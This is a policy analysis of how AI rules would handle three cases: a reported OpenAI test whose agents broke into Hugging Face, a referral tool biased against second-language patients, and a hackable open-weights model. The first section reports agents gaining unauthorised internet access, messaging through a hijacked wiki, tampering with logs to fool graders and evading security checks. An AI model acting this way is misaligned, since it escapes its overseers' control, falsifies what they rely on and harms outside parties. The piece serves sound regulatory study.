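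The test's design was partly responsible. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Better tasks and clearer instructions might have prevented much of the trouble without limiting the models' abilities.

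### What the rules would have changed in July

California already required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but an official in the governor's emergency office told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why that is debatable. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition.

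The evidence of deception has become stronger since that hearing. OpenAI reported that the models had sometimes tried to tamper with their logs to fool the software that graded them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident at OpenAI's invitation, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. It is still debatable whether the incident showed a higher risk of catastrophe. California's attorney general is investigating, and OpenAI, which opposed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, now wants the state to strengthen its law.

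A reporting deadline would not have sped up OpenAI's July announcement, because the company went public a day after it made the connection. The benefit would have come from reporting the earlier warnings. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if it harms nobody. If the unauthorised internet access on 26 May counted, and the models were above the compute threshold, the report would have been due around 29 May, six weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI would have had to recognise the warnings to report them, and in early July the leaders of its incident response did not know how significant the message board was. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a similar failure. OpenAI agents had used an abandoned website to exchange messages for two months, and outside researchers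 found them.

The bill's outside assessments might have missed the warnings too. An assessment every six months, on a random date, would have had about a one-in-four chance of falling in the 43 days between the first unauthorised access and the second. Evaluators with permanent access, such as those Anthropic admitted in October, would have been there the whole time. Even then, only OpenAI could have stopped the test, because the government's emergency power requires an imminent catastrophic risk and nothing in May or June clearly pointed to one.

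Whether the EU AI Act's reporting rules cover the break-in depends on which model is at issue. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's exemption for testing probably puts the break-in outside those rules. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol has been released and is available in Europe. OpenAI's report partly supports this reply. Although the research model did most of the damage and Sol was running without its usual safeguards, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and others copied private data. The European Commission therefore has a stronger case over Sol than over the research model.

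Küsters would copy aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed to limit their review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response. An investigator with legal powers would not have to accept those terms.

Precautionary rules would have helped only if they covered work inside the company. According to DW, the American government had just used its voluntary review of new models to delay GPT-5.6 over national security concerns, and the model went on sale in July. That review did not apply to the research model, because OpenAI was not releasing it. A power to block releases would not have covered it either. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could have prevented the break-in if it had begun before OpenAI trained the models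 and if training them took more than 10^25 operations. If the pause had begun in June, a court would have had to decide whether testing an existing model counts as developing it.

A pause would also have stopped a test that OpenAI was running to find out what safeguards its models needed. A containment rule would be more precise. It could require a developer to show that its test environment can withstand an attack by the model inside it, and to stop the test as soon as an agent gets out. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to stop in May. The AI Office now asks developers whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), but it gained the power to demand an answer only in August.

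Sector regulation would have changed nothing, because neither company has a sector regulator. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement instead.

### A hospital tool that fails one group of patients

A company builds a tool on a general-purpose model to help doctors decide which patients to refer to a heart specialist. At one hospital, 1,000 patients a year need a referral, and 80 of them describe their symptoms in a second language. The tool does much worse with those 80.

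| Patients who need a referral | Number | Missed with the tool | Missed by doctors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language speakers | 920 | 46 (5%) | 74 (8%) |
| Second-language speakers | 80 | 12 (15%) | 6 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 58 (5.8%) | 80 (8%) |

On average, the tool is a clear improvement, so a reviewer who looks only at the last row would approve it. Under American medical-device rules, a reviewer might catch the problem before sale, but only if the tool counts as a device and the reviewer asks for results by language. Software that advises doctors may not count as a device.

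After the launch, the hospital is in the best position to notice the problem, but it would take time. The tool would miss about three second-language patients every three months, compared with one if it treated everyone equally. Even an equal tool would miss three or more in a quarter about 8% of the time, so one such quarter would not alarm anyone. Twelve misses in a year, when about four would be expected, would be very strong evidence of unequal treatment. But the hospital would see the pattern only if it recorded patients' languages and later learned which of them had needed a specialist. Twenty similar hospitals that pooled their records could probably find it within a month.

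The hospital could then switch the tool off the same day, without asking a regulator, but it should do so only for second-language patients. That would reduce the number of missed patients from 58 to about 52, while a general ban, which would switch it off for everyone, would increase the number to 80. Someone who knows how the tool performs in each group can choose the narrower remedy.

The EU's risk-based rules will eventually cover this case well. From August 2028, the tool's maker will have to check for bias before sale and report serious incidents afterwards. Freshfields notes that an incident can count as serious even if it leads to death or serious harm only indirectly, as a missed referral might. The Act's definition also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination could count even if nobody died. The maker can already demand the underlying model's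 documentation, but it may not show how the model handles patients who struggle to describe chest pain.

American frontier laws would not cover this case. If 500 such hospitals used the tool, it would miss 4,000 more second-language patients a year than if it worked as well for them as for everyone else. This harm would not count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act because it would not come from a single incident.

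A pause on training would not help either, since the tool runs on a model that already exists. If the pause covered fine-tuning, it could even prevent the developer from fixing the model. Senator Sanders's data center bill makes the approval of AI products a condition for ending its moratorium. That approval would work much like medical-device review, and would fail in the same way if officials checked only the average.

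### A downloadable model that turns out to be dangerous

A company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and publishes its weights. A month later, researchers discover that, with cheap fine-tuning, the model can break into the control systems of water plants. By then, people have downloaded 50,000 copies.

The model is below every compute threshold in the laws and bills discussed so far. In Europe, because the model has an open licence, its developer has few duties beyond those on copyright and training content. Nobody has to test the model for dangerous abilities before release. A trigger based on benchmarks, which King proposed for the FRONTIER Act, could have covered the model, but only if the chosen tests had detected the ability without the fine-tuning.

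Outsiders are more likely to notice the danger here than in the other two cases, because anyone can examine the model. But the danger is much harder to stop. The developer and the hosting site can block new downloads within minutes. The Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk and order its withdrawal from the European market. Even if these measures eliminated 99% of the copies, 500 would remain, and an attacker needs only one. An American emergency order would have the same problem, even if it could apply to a model this small.

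The superintelligence bill's ban on "precursor" traits does not depend on compute, so it could cover this model's hacking ability. The threat of prison might persuade a developer to test more carefully or keep the weights private. But a developer that honestly did not know about the ability might not have been reckless.

Restricting open models would also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", since countless open models are already available, many of them from abroad.

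A delay before publishing the weights would be less burdensome than a ban. The developer could first offer the model only on its own servers, where it could still withdraw access, and let outsiders test it. In this case a month might have been enough, but only if the testers could also fine-tune the model. None of the bills discussed so far requires such a delay.

Sector regulation was useless in July but becomes important once nobody can recall the model. A water regulator can warn every plant, require repairs and check that plants make them. The repairs also protect the plants against other attackers, but sector regulation does nothing for targets without a regulator.

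### The cases side by side

"Proposed" marks answers that depend on provisions not yet enacted. The EU's rules for medical tools are already law but do not apply until August 2028.

| Case and approach | Would prevent | Would only reveal | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Break-in:** risk-based | Possibly the break-in, with a containment rule (proposed) | The break-in, if the EU's Act applies; perhaps the warnings in May, under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The whole incident, on the California emergency office's reading of SB 53 |
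| **Break-in:** sector-specific | Nothing | Nothing | The whole incident |
| **Break-in:** precautionary | The break-in, if a pause began before training (proposed) | Nothing | Internal tests, if the rule covers only release (voluntary review now; compulsory testing or blocking proposed) |
| **Hospital tool:** risk-based | The bias, if the maker checks each group (EU, from 2028) | Serious incidents after sale (EU, from 2028) | All of it, under American state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
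| **Hospital tool:** sector-specific | The bias, if the tool is a device and reviewers check each group | Harm after launch, if hospitals track each group | Bias before sale, if the tool is not a device |
| **Hospital tool:** precautionary | The bias, if product approval checks each group (proposed) | Nothing | A tool already in use, under a training pause (proposed) |
| **Downloadable model:** risk-based | Further downloads in the EU, once the Commission acts | More about the danger, after EU designation | The release, and copies already downloaded |
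| **Downloadable model:** sector-specific | Some attacks, if operators repair their systems | Attacks on regulated operators that must report them | The release, and attacks on unregulated targets |
| **Downloadable model:** precautionary | Possibly the release, under the ban on dangerous traits (proposed) | Nothing | The model, under a pause that starts at 10^25 (proposed) |
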